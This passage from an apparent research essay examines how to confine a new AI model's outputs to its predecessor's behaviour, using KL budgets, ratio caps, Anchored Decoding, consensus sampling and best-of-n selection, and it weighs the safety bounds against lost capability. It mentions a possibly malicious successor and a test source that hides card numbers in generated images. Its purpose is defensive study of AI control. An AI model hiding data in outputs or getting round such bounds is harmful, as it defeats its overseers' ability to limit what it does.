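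Other researchers would rather fix the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a tighter KL limit still leaves the model optimizing a flawed reward. In the experiments in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty helped a lot with an ordinary reward model but made results worse with one trained to err on the low side. Fixing the reward is sensible during training, but it doesn't help a developer who already has a finished successor and can't tell what it is trying to do. That developer needs a limit that holds whatever the successor's aims are, which a KL penalty doesn't provide.

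### The size of a safe bound

The table shows how small a KL budget must be to give a real guarantee about a harm that the predecessor causes once in a billion attempts. The last column uses Pinsker's inequality, under which no event's probability can change by more than the square root of half the divergence in nats.

| Highest harm rate allowed | Ratio cap | KL budget for the whole task | Most that any success rate can change under the budget |
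|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.15 nats | 27 percentage points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.001 nats | 2.3 percentage points |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.000006 nats | 0.17 percentage points |

A model held to a KL budget of six millionths of a nat is practically a copy of its predecessor. A KL budget is therefore either too loose to protect against rare catastrophes or too tight to allow any useful improvement, and only a ratio cap or a cut-off over the whole task is worth considering for this purpose.

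The guarantee from a ratio cap depends on the estimate of ε, the predecessor's rate of harm. If the predecessor has had 300 million conversations without causing the harm, we can be 95% confident that its rate in similar conversations is below about one in a hundred million. To keep the new model's rate below one in a million on that evidence, the developer can set the cap no higher than 100. A larger cap requires some other argument that ε is lower, such as that the predecessor lacks the ability to cause the harm.

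### What abstention costs

With such a tight cap, the successor's preferred reply will often be unavailable. One simple system gives each reply with either the successor's probability or k times the predecessor's, whichever is smaller, and abstains the rest of the time. In the earlier example with three possible replies and a cap of 10, the successor would give reply C 60% of the time, but the cap allows only 1%. The system gives A 15% of the time, B 25% and C 1%, and abstains the other 59%.

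Instead of abstaining, the system could hand the request to the predecessor. This raises the effective cap from 10 to just under 11, but the user at least gets the predecessor's answer. Handing over in the middle of a long task, though, could be worse than never starting. A predecessor that takes over a half-finished database migration may not be able to complete or undo it.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy for the imitation problem, a *pessimistic* imitator, also relies on abstention. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. The pessimistic imitator uses 60%, 20% and 0%. These add up to 80%, so it asks a human for help the other 20% of the time.

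If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never assigns an action more probability than the trusted people would. A KL budget or ratio cap relative to the imitator therefore guarantees that the system is at least as close to those people. If the set is wide enough, the true hypothesis stays in the set with high probability, but the system may have no permitted action, so it must be able to refuse.

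The requests for help become rarer over time. The theorem is that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all steps, is finite. This still allows many requests. For example, a probability of t^(−0.4) at step t would satisfy the theorem and lead to about 6,600 requests on average in the first million steps.

If a million wrong hypotheses all seem more plausible than the true one, and each differs from it at a different moment, the system may need a million requests to eliminate them. A defender of the method argued in a forum debate that deceptive hypotheses would tend to go wrong at the same important moments, so one request would eliminate many. A critic replied that if a deceptive hypothesis can be a hundred bits shorter than the true one, there could be around 2¹⁰⁰ of them. They did not settle how much shorter such a hypothesis might be.

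There is also no practical version of the pessimistic imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses. But where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to rely on this without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant hypothesis. They also accept that even a perfect version may have to give up some superhuman solutions, because it must avoid radically inhuman behaviour.

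## What has confinement cost in experiments?

Anchored Decoding, which He and colleagues developed to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted books, is the closest thing to a real test of confinement. A small model, TinyComma 1.8B, stands in for the predecessor. They trained it on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text, so it is very unlikely to reproduce a copyrighted novel. The successor is Llama 3.1 70B, which has about forty times as many parameters and can reproduce long passages from some of those novels. The harm is verbatim copying, which a program can measure directly.

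TinyComma isn't an earlier generation of Llama and has no record of use. The reason to trust it is that it wasn't trained on the books, which is a version of the argument from lack of ability.

### How Anchored Decoding works

Before each token, both models compute a probability for every possible next token. The program then looks for the distribution closest to Llama's among those within a set KL divergence of TinyComma's. If Llama's own distribution is within that limit, the program uses it unchanged. If the limit is zero, the program uses TinyComma's. Otherwise it mixes the two with a weighted geometric mean:

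C(y) ∝ P(y)^(1 − w) × S(y)^w

Here P(y), S(y) and C(y) are the probabilities that TinyComma, Llama and the confined system give to token y. The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The program searches for the weight w, between 0 and 1, that reaches the limit exactly.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and TinyComma gives the second a probability of 1% while Llama gives it 99%. With a limit of 0.1 nats, the confined system gives the second token about 8%. With 1.6 nats, it gives 50%. Above about 4.5 nats, the limit has no effect and the confined system matches Llama's 99%.

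The limit for each token is a base allowance, which the developer chooses, plus whatever the earlier tokens did not use. With a base allowance of 1.5 nats, the first eleven tokens have a total allowance of 16.5 nats. If the first ten used only 3, the eleventh can use up to 13.5. The two models agree about most tokens, so the unused allowance usually grows until they disagree sharply.

The program also lowers the starting budget for some replies. For each token in the prompt, it computes the logarithm of the ratio of Llama's probability to TinyComma's. It averages the five largest positive values and subtracts the result, called the *prefix debt*, from the budget. A high prefix debt suggests that Llama has memorised the text, such as the opening of a famous novel. He and colleagues found that copying tends to begin early in a continuation, so it makes sense for the limit to be strictest there.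 With a debt of 4 nats and a base allowance of 0.1, the system copies TinyComma exactly for the first 40 tokens. With a base allowance of 5, the same debt reduces the first token's limit to 1 nat and has little effect after that.

### How much usefulness survived

He and his colleagues had the models continue passages from 16 novels for up to 200 tokens, and measured the overlap with the real text in six ways. They then calculated how much of the gap between Llama and TinyComma each setting closed. To measure usefulness, they had the models write biographies and used web searches to check what share of the factual claims were supported. An AI judge also rated the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5.

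Among the settings that closed at least 75% of the copying gap, the best scored 0.53 for factuality and 4.02 for fluency. TinyComma alone scored 0.09 and 3.0, and unconfined Llama scored 0.52 and 4.04. The confined system therefore lost almost no factuality or fluency compared with Llama. Its 0.01 lead in factuality is within the variation between runs.

The full results show what a stricter setting would have cost. The copying column averages the six measures.

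| Base allowance per token | Total for 200 tokens | Copying gap closed | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 0 nats | 100% | 0.09 | 3.02 |
| 0.1 nats | 20 nats | 100% | 0.10 | 3.14 |
| 0.5 nats | 100 nats | 99.9% | 0.24 | 3.52 |
| 1 nat | 200 nats | 99.8% | 0.43 | 3.77 |
| 1.5 nats | 300 nats | 99.6% | 0.48 | 3.86 |
| 3 nats | 600 nats | 94% | 0.53 | 4.01 |
| 5 nats | 1,000 nats | 80% | 0.53 | 4.02 |
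| Llama, unconfined | No limit | 0% | 0.52 | 4.04 |

The best qualifying result used 5 nats per token, but 1.5 nats seems a better trade-off. At 1.5 nats, nearly all the extra copying disappears, and the system keeps about 91% of Llama's advantage over TinyComma in factuality and 82% in fluency. Usefulness falls quickly below 1 nat.

He and colleagues also tried the 1.5-nat setting on other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, TinyComma solved 1.8%, unconfined Llama solved 50.6%, and the confined system solved 48.8%. On news summaries, scored by overlap with a reference summary, TinyComma scored 0.092, unconfined Llama 0.156, and the confined system 0.139. Running both models made generation only about 1.1 times slower.

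The programming result is the most encouraging of these for usefulness but the least encouraging for safety. The confined system succeeded about 27 times as often as the model it was supposed to stay close to. A bound that preserves nearly all of Llama's programming ability would presumably also preserve most of its ability to write malicious programs.

### What the budget guarantees

At 5 nats per token, the total budget for 200 tokens is 1,000 nats, less any prefix debt. Making a one-in-a-billion event certain takes only 20.7 nats, so this budget guarantees nothing about a harm that rare. It prevents an event from becoming certain only if the event's probability under the predecessor was below about one in 10⁴³⁴.

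Even the strictest setting, a total of 20 nats, guarantees almost no protection against a rare catastrophe. If there is no prefix debt, it still lets the probability of a one-in-a-billion harm rise to about 97%. At that setting, the confined system loses almost all of Llama's advantage in factuality and writes biographies hardly more accurate than TinyComma's.

The limit does reduce copying, because it grows gradually with each token rather than because of its total size. When Llama reproduces a memorised passage, it often assigns a probability near 1 to a next token that TinyComma rates as unlikely. He et al. checked this by comparing passages from the novels with biographies and with recent Reddit stories that Llama could not have seen in training. The two models' predictions differed most extremely on the novels. A gradually growing limit hinders the choice of such tokens but leaves most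 ordinary writing unaffected.

Another of their tests supports this explanation. They made the whole budget available at the start, let Llama write freely until the budget ran out, and then switched to TinyComma. The total and the formal guarantee were the same, but the balance between copying and usefulness was worse, so timing clearly matters. In one example, from Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*, the system wrote its own continuation with an allowance of 10 nats per token, but with 15 it began with Tartt's words, exactly as unconfined Llama did.

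The result may therefore not apply to other harms. Anchored Decoding might do very little to stop bad advice or a deceptive plan written in ordinary sentences, and He and colleagues did not test such harms.

In tests, a version that caps the probability ratio at each token instead of the KL divergence produced more fluent but less factual text for a given reduction in copying. But because caps on single tokens multiply, even a cap of 0.1 nats per token would let a 200-token reply become about 485 million times as likely.

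A cap of 1,000 on the whole reply would limit the KL divergence to 6.9 nats, about a third of the total at the strictest setting in the table. A system built like Anchored Decoding and held to that cap would probably be almost identical to TinyComma. But Anchored Decoding imitates Llama token by token, so it uses up its budget on differences of style as well as differences of fact. A confined system that kept TinyComma's style and used the whole budget to get the facts right should do better.

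### When the reference model is confidently wrong

A tight budget reduces accuracy most for unusual facts. TinyComma described IU, a South Korean singer, as an American man and a member of the Black Eyed Peas. With 0.5 nats per token, the confined system called her an actress from Los Angeles. With 1 nat it got her nationality right, and with 2 nats it wrote the same text as Llama. Across all the biographies, as the budget grew, factuality recovered quickly for well-known people and more slowly for obscure ones. He et al. acknowledge that their method can mistake a rare fact for a memorised passage, because Llama gives both a much higher probability than TinyComma does.

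They also report that a stronger reference model reduces the loss of usefulness. In another test they confined the large model Qwen 2.5 72B, and set the budget per byte because Qwen and the reference models divide text into tokens differently. With 0.1 nats per byte, factuality was 0.20 when the reference was the 7-billion-parameter Comma and 0.14 when it was TinyComma. But Comma alone already scored 0.16 and TinyComma 0.09, so adding Qwen raised the score by about 0.05 in each case. At that budget, most of the difference between the two systems came from Comma's own higher score.

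A trained reference model can also restrict a new model more than an untrained one would. In Bostock's toy experiment in *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, described earlier, a confident sequence predictor limited the achievable reward to well below what an untrained network allowed. This can happen when the trained network is confident in a wrong answer. If it gives the right item a probability of one in a million, making that item certain takes 13.8 nats of KL divergence, compared with 2.3 nats for an untrained network that chooses evenly among ten items. Over a sequence of twenty items, the totals are 276 and 46 nats.

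Bostock's reward was unrelated to what the predictor had learned, which made the conflict unusually severe. A real predecessor would normally have been trained for much the same purpose as its successor. The experiment is more relevant to questions on which the older model has learned a common mistake, such as an outdated medical recommendation. On those questions, confinement penalises the correct answer more heavily when the older model is confident in its mistake.

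### How often a stricter system refuses

Unlike Anchored Decoding, which always produces an answer, the method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) sometimes abstains, which allows it a much stronger guarantee. The developer has several models and assumes that some number s of them are safe, without knowing which. The program picks a model at random, draws a reply from it and computes each model's probability of giving that reply. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of them all. If it rejects R replies in a row, it abstains.

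Suppose a developer has three models and assumes that two are safe. If one model gives a reply a probability of 30% and the other two each give it 0.1%, the program has about a 1% chance of accepting it. If all three models give a reply the same probability, the program always accepts it.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the program causes any given harm at most R times as often as the s safest models do on average. With just a predecessor and a successor, and s set to 1, each attempt returns a given reply with the smaller of the probabilities the two models assign to it. After R attempts, the reply can be at most R times as likely as it was under the predecessor, so R works like a ratio cap.

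The chance of abstaining after R attempts is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Z depends on how much the models' output distributions overlap. Kalai and colleagues give an example with three models, where the two safe ones overlap by 0.2. They show that the chance of abstaining is then at most 0.9^R, which is about 35% after ten attempts and 1% after 44.

Another experiment tested consensus sampling on images with hidden messages. Two of the three sources generated ordinary images with a model called Janus-Pro-7B. The third used the same model but hid a 20-digit card number in each image, undetectable by eye. Picking a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

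With only 30 prompts, the true rate of tampered images could be as high as 12%. The abstention rates are about as favourable as they could be, because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. Each attempt should succeed half the time in this set-up, which roughly matches the results. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a check that the method works as the theory predicts, not as a measure of how it would perform in practice.

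Two different language models may overlap very little, even if both are harmless, and the overlap can shrink exponentially as replies get longer. Suppose two models differ only in style. At each choice between two phrasings, one model uses the first phrasing 60% of the time and the other uses it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 80% for a single choice, about 4% over 100 choices, and roughly one in 20,000 over 400. With 1,000 attempts at a reply containing 400 such choices, the program would abstain about 95% of the time.

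The problem is much smaller for short answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models might overlap enough on yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and factual identifications. For longer texts, they discuss ways of making models more alike. A developer could similarly train the successor to write in its predecessor's style, which would avoid some of the abstention caused by differences in style.

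Kalai and colleagues consider another loss unavoidable. Their program discards any answer that only one model would give, even the best one, because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". They compare such a model to Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the American standards agency NIST approved. It seemed the best-designed option at the time but later turned out to contain a back door planted by the National Security Agency.

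This drawback is especially serious for confinement. When several models have similar ability, one only occasionally finds a good answer that the others miss, but a developer trains a successor precisely so that it will give answers its predecessor would not.

### Can the system avoid refusing?

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. If the program rejects R replies in a row, it picks from the few that came closest to acceptance. It returns the one with the highest total probability across the models, leaving out the s lowest probabilities. In tests with simulated unsafe models, average abstention fell from 75.75% to zero, and the share of requests answered by a safe model rose from 12.56% to 77.42%.

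The improvement is less impressive when abstentions are counted separately from unsafe answers. The original method abstained on 75.75% of requests, answered 12.56% with a safe model, and answered the remaining 11.69% with an unsafe one. The new method answered 22.58% with an unsafe model. Removing abstention therefore produced many more safe answers but also nearly doubled the share of requests that an unsafe model answered. If a harmless refusal is much better than a dangerous answer, the original method may still be preferable.

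The new method's risk bound has an extra term, which is the chance of rejecting R replies in a row multiplied by the chance that the fallback then returns something harmful. The paper treats this term as negligible because the chance of R straight rejections shrinks exponentially as R grows. But in the example of two models that differ only in style, the chance of rejecting every reply is still about 95% after 1,000 attempts. Nearly every answer would come from the fallback, which the original guarantee doesn't cover. The new method abstains less often, but it gives up the guarantee in exactly the cases where the original method would have refused.

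### What KL penalties cost in reasoning training

There is much more evidence about the KL penalty that developers use in training. Experiments with this penalty compare a model with an earlier version of itself, of the same size, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. They can show whether staying near the starting point hinders learning, but not how much usefulness a finished model would lose if it were held to a hard bound around a smaller one.

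Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of mathematics and physics problems. The penalty had no consistent effect on the model's average score. The average was 59.87% with the penalty and 60.27% without it, and removing the penalty raised the score on three of the tests and lowered it on the other two. When they also changed how the training divided rewards among correct answers, the average was higher with the penalty (66.53%) than without it (65.65%).

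One likely reason that removing such a penalty makes little difference is that the penalty is very weak. Jia and colleagues give the example of a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty weight of 0.001. With these values, the ideal result of training would multiply the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, so the penalty hardly restricts the model.

In a separate experiment, they strengthened the penalty relative to the reward, reducing this factor from e⁵⁰⁰⁰ to e²⁰⁰⁰ and then to e²⁰⁰. The model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. Even the smallest factor, about 10⁸⁷, is vastly more than any safe ratio cap. So a penalty can impair learning even when it is far too weak to guarantee safety.

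In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a clearer trade-off with a 3-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and did better on reasoning problems for most of training. Later its reasoning scores began to fall, while those of the model with the penalty kept rising. The model without the penalty also did worse on general tests throughout, and its results were less stable. Hong and colleagues attribute this to training gradually overwriting what the model already knew.

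The penalty's protection against forgetting doesn't carry over to confinement, because the developer has already finished training the successor before bounding its outputs. The penalty's harm to reasoning seems more relevant, especially because Hong and colleagues argued that a uniform penalty made it extremely difficult for the model to learn problems that were very hard for the original version. They therefore reduced the penalty on correct answers more when the model failed more often at the same problem. If seven attempts out of eight failed, the one correct answer received about 29% of the usual penalty.

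With this change and a second one that discouraged long wrong answers, the model's score on a visual mathematics test rose from 57.8 to 66.2, and its score on a general test of college-level knowledge rose from 47.6 to 48.9. Hong and colleagues could relax the penalty on hard problems because they were not relying on it for safety. A developer who relies on a ratio cap for safety can't make the same exception, even though the cap reduces usefulness most on the hardest problems.

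## How much of a newer model's gain could its predecessor already reach?

How much a ratio cap reduces the new model's usefulness on hard problems depends on how often the predecessor already solves them. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a task. They usually report it as a curve showing the share of problems a model solves within one attempt, two, four and so on, often up to several hundred.

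If the predecessor solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A cap of k limits the confined system's chance of success to min(1, kp), and pass@k is always between about 63% and 100% of that ceiling. For example, if p is one in 1,000 and k is 1,000, the ceiling is 100% and pass@k is 63%. The predecessor's pass@k curve therefore gives a slightly low estimate of what a confined system could achieve under each cap, provided that the system can recognise a right answer.

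The predecessor's score from single attempts is not enough to tell how much of the gain it could already reach. If it scores 10% because it solves every problem one time in ten, a cap of 10 could raise the score to 100%. If it solves a tenth of the problems every time and never solves the rest, no cap would raise the score.

If the predecessor solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, a cap of about 1,000 could let the confined system solve it every time. In the earlier examples, that was about the largest safe cap. If the predecessor fails a million times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below three in a million. A cap of 1,000 would then limit the confined system to a success rate of at most 0.3%, and reaching 90% would take a cap of at least 300,000. A thousand failures in a row are much weaker evidence, because they are compatible with a success rate of 0.29%, at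 which a cap of 1,000 would still allow the confined system to succeed every time.

### Base models and their trained descendants

Much of the evidence comes from a debate about reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as solving mathematics problems and writing programs that have to pass tests. Developers start with a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text. They have it attempt many problems, check the answers automatically, and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems the base model could not, or only solves the same problems more reliably. Here, the base model stands in for the predecessor and the trained model for the successor.

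Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on six sets of mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to AIME, a hard American competition. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every set when given tens or hundreds of attempts, even where the trained models had started almost 30 percentage points ahead. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

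A model that makes hundreds of attempts might get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems in the school arithmetic set, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. On AIME, the same was true of five of the six problems the researchers could judge clearly. The curves crossed in the same way on programming problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

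Their comparison of six training methods suggests that a cap of a few hundred would not reduce usefulness here. After training, the models' one-attempt scores were still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A confined system with a cap of 256 around the base model could therefore, in principle, have beaten every trained model by that margin, but it would have needed a nearly perfect way to recognise right answers, which the trained models evidently lacked.

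### Why training can lose rare solutions

It seems odd that a model should lose the ability to solve some problems by practising mathematics. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the loss mainly to problems that the base model solves at least about once in 500 attempts but less than once in ten. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

This training method compares a small group of attempts at the same problem, often eight, and favours those that succeeded. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success and so provide no useful signal. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model's answers less varied in general, and a rare correct solution can disappear before training reinforces it.

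Zhou's remedy is to first try the base model eight times on each problem. If all eight attempts fail, training keeps the model close to the base model on that problem instead of optimizing for the reward. In three training runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this produced higher scores than ordinary training, both with one attempt and with many. A uniform KL penalty seems to be a poor substitute. When Yue and colleagues added a weak one, the one-attempt score stayed about the same and the score with 128 attempts (pass@128) was much lower.

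A cap of between 10 and 500 would bring the problems Zhou describes within reach, so a trained model's failure on them is not evidence that a confined system would fail too. However, a predecessor with a long record of use has normally been through this kind of training itself, and may have lost some of the rare solutions that its own base model could find. Using that base model as the reference would restore them, but the base model has no record of use.

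### Training that goes beyond the base model

Two papers from 2026 report descendants that solve problems their base models could not. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran the cleaner experiment, described in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They invented a small formal language in which a symbol can expand into a string of other symbols; for example, b might become dff. They trained a model from scratch on chains of single expansions and contractions, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to one particular symbol within 256 tokens.

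On the easiest of five levels, the shortest step-by-step solution just fits into 256 tokens. Each higher level adds one more step, so the model has to find shortcuts that do several steps at once. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of the 16 problems on the easiest level, three on the next, one on the third, and none on the two hardest. After training, the model could reliably solve problems on the hardest levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on the three easiest.

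Because those zeros cover 32 problems, we can be 95% certain that the base model's average success rate on the two hardest levels is below about one in 11,000. A cap of 1,000 would therefore limit a confined system to an average success rate of about 9% on those levels, however good the successor was.

The model learned the shortcuts gradually. Early in training, it mostly used the single steps it already knew. Later it combined them into new rules, which it increasingly reused on other problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits. After training, it produced valid short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before. In both tasks, shorter solutions are better, and it is unclear how often that is true of real work.

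In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five starting models on ordinary competition mathematics. They first made 256 attempts at each training problem to find those a model could barely solve or not solve at all. They then taught the model worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve, continued with reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole procedure twice. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

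The worked solutions came from a teacher, so the trained models learned from information that their base models lacked. This makes the result weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone, but the setup is closer to that of a real successor, which has usually learned from material its predecessor never saw.

### A few decisions that the base model would not make

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined where a trained model departs from its base, using Qwen3-4B and a descendant they had trained on mathematics. The training had raised the one-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed.

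The program took about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 per solution, from the trained model. This raised the base model's score to 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the improvement from training. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, produced 35% of the improvement by itself. Many of the later borrowed tokens only changed the wording, such as "maybe" for "perhaps". Others made the base model pause to check a result. In one solution, the base model had added up two sets of answers and was about to start a new section. The program inserted the trained model's token, "Wait", and the base model then found that it had counted one answer twice.

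Zhang and colleagues do not report how likely the borrowed tokens were under the base model. They found that the base model was usually unsure of its next token where the two models' predictions diverged most, so many of the borrowed tokens may have been fairly plausible. Even so, each one at least doubles the combined ratio, because the program uses it with certainty, while the base model gives a probability of at most 50% to any token that is not its first choice. With 250 borrowed tokens, the finished solution is at least 2²⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, times as likely as it was under the base model.

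No safe ratio cap would allow anything close to this. Yet the base model could solve 61.6% of the same problems within 256 attempts, slightly more than the trained model's 61.4%. A cap of 256 would therefore allow correct answers to most of the problems, but the confined system would have to use solutions that the base model might have written. A cap could also allow a single change near the start. If the base model opened with "Alright" one time in a hundred, a cap of 100 would let the confined system do so every time.

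The mixed system solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts. This is clearly more than the trained model solved, but the lead over the base model could be due to chance, so Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created solutions that were unavailable before.

### Eliciting a capability or creating one

Li and Liu distinguish *capability elicitation*, in which a model uses its existing abilities more reliably, from *capability creation*, in which it gains new ones. Neither a higher score nor the name of the training method is enough to tell them apart. Training a model to imitate examples can create a capability if the examples contain something new, while reinforcement learning may only elicit an existing one. The main evidence for elicitation is that the original model also succeeds when given many more attempts.

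Li and Liu don't specify how many attempts are realistic, which depends on the purpose. For confinement, the largest safe cap can serve as the limit. An ability that the predecessor shows once in 500 attempts is within reach under a cap of 1,000, but if the developer has to lower the cap to 10, the success rate is at most 2%.

Li and Liu expect reward alone to do little more than elicit abilities the model already has, and think that creating new ones usually depends on search, tools, interaction with an environment or new information. The teacher's solutions in Cai and colleagues' experiment fit this well. The invented language is harder to explain this way, because the model developed new rules when rewarded only for correct final answers. But Li and Liu's claim is mainly about training that stays close to the original model, and a long series of small updates can end up far from it.

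### Larger models and later generations

A base model and the version trained from it are the same size and have learned from the same original text. A real successor is usually larger and has learned from more or better data, so these comparisons probably overstate how much of its ability the predecessor could reach. Yue and colleagues found a sign of this when they tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts both were given, unlike the models trained with rewards alone.

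Zhang and colleagues also ran the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on the same 120 problems, which allows a modest comparison of sizes. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Attempts | 4B base | 4B trained | 8B base | 8B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 29.6 | 27.3 | 42.6 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
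| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

The trained 4B model needed only four attempts to match the trained 8B model's score on one attempt. In principle, a cap of 4 around the smaller model would therefore allow the larger model's overall score, though not necessarily by solving the same problems. But the two models belong to the same generation, and the larger is only twice the size of the smaller.

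Models from different companies show a similar pattern. *FATE* (2025) tests models on formal proofs in algebra at three levels of difficulty. On the easiest level, OpenAI's o3 proved 24.8% of the theorems at the first attempt, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proved 11.6%. With eight attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 29.0%. No model proved any theorems on the hardest level.

Extra attempts bring diminishing returns. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) ran 21 models up to 1,024 times on a set of hard problems. For nearly all of them, each doubling of attempts added roughly the same number of points, with some signs of levelling off towards the end. If that holds generally, tightening a cap from 1,000 to 100 lowers the score by about as many points as tightening it from 100 to 10.

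The levelling off was more pronounced on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard unpublished problems. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems on the three lower tiers in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 points and the last added only 1.5. Epoch AI also picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran it another 100 times on each, without success. GPT-5 might still solve some of them within a cap of 1,000 attempts. Epoch AI notes that a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time, would take about 700 attempts for an even chance of one success.

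GPT-5.4 Pro, a later model from the same company, solved 50% of these problems in a single run, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5 had reached 46% in 32 runs, so a cap of 32 around GPT-5 would in principle have allowed a score almost as high as its successor's. This is perhaps the closest available comparison to confining a new model to its predecessor's behaviour, and the result is fairly encouraging for confinement, but it covers only a few months of progress.

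On the hardest tier, more of the improvement was new. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that the model solved 15 of the 48 problems, including four that no model had solved before. Earlier models had solved the other eleven, though not necessarily OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records that GPT-5 Pro had solved eight problems in two runs. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved another problem that no model had solved before, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that made much of the intended work unnecessary. A predecessor with the same search tool might have found the preprint too.

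Comparisons with the newest models are harder because the benchmark has been corrected. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that all the models of the time together, over repeated runs, would solve less than 70% of the original FrontierMath problems. In 2026 its audit found errors in 42% of those problems, according to Digital Applied (2026), so the scoring program may have rejected some correct answers from older models. On the corrected set, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three lower tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The difference suggests that Fable 5 can solve problems its predecessors could not, but an unknown part of it is due to the corrections.

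Proofs of long-open problems are probably among the gains that a predecessor is least able to reach. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten such problems. One of its proofs showed that *non-sofic groups* exist, which are algebraic structures that rearrangements of finite sets can't closely imitate. Such a proof may well need a long series of unlikely steps. If it took forty steps, and an older model had a one in ten chance of choosing each, that model would find the proof once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, far beyond the reach of any safe cap. But a problem can also stay open because nobody has given it to the right model. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two other models, Sol and Fable, also proved Astra's result once it was known. Only a record of the predecessor's failed attempts would show that a proof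 was beyond it, and Epoch AI complains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive proofs.

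## Does a larger model still help by checking answers?

If the predecessor solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a few hundred attempts will probably include a right answer, but someone has to find it. The successor could be used only for this job. The predecessor writes n drafts in reply to the same request, the successor returns the number of the draft it rates highest, and a program passes that draft to the user unchanged. This method, known as *best-of-n*, doesn't require the developer to mix the two models' outputs or compute how likely each reply was.

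### Why the choice obeys a ratio cap

The system can give a reply y only if the predecessor wrote y at least once in n attempts. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − P(y))^n, which is at most n × P(y). Best-of-n therefore has a ratio cap of n, so if the predecessor causes a harm at rate ε, the system causes it at a rate of at most nε.

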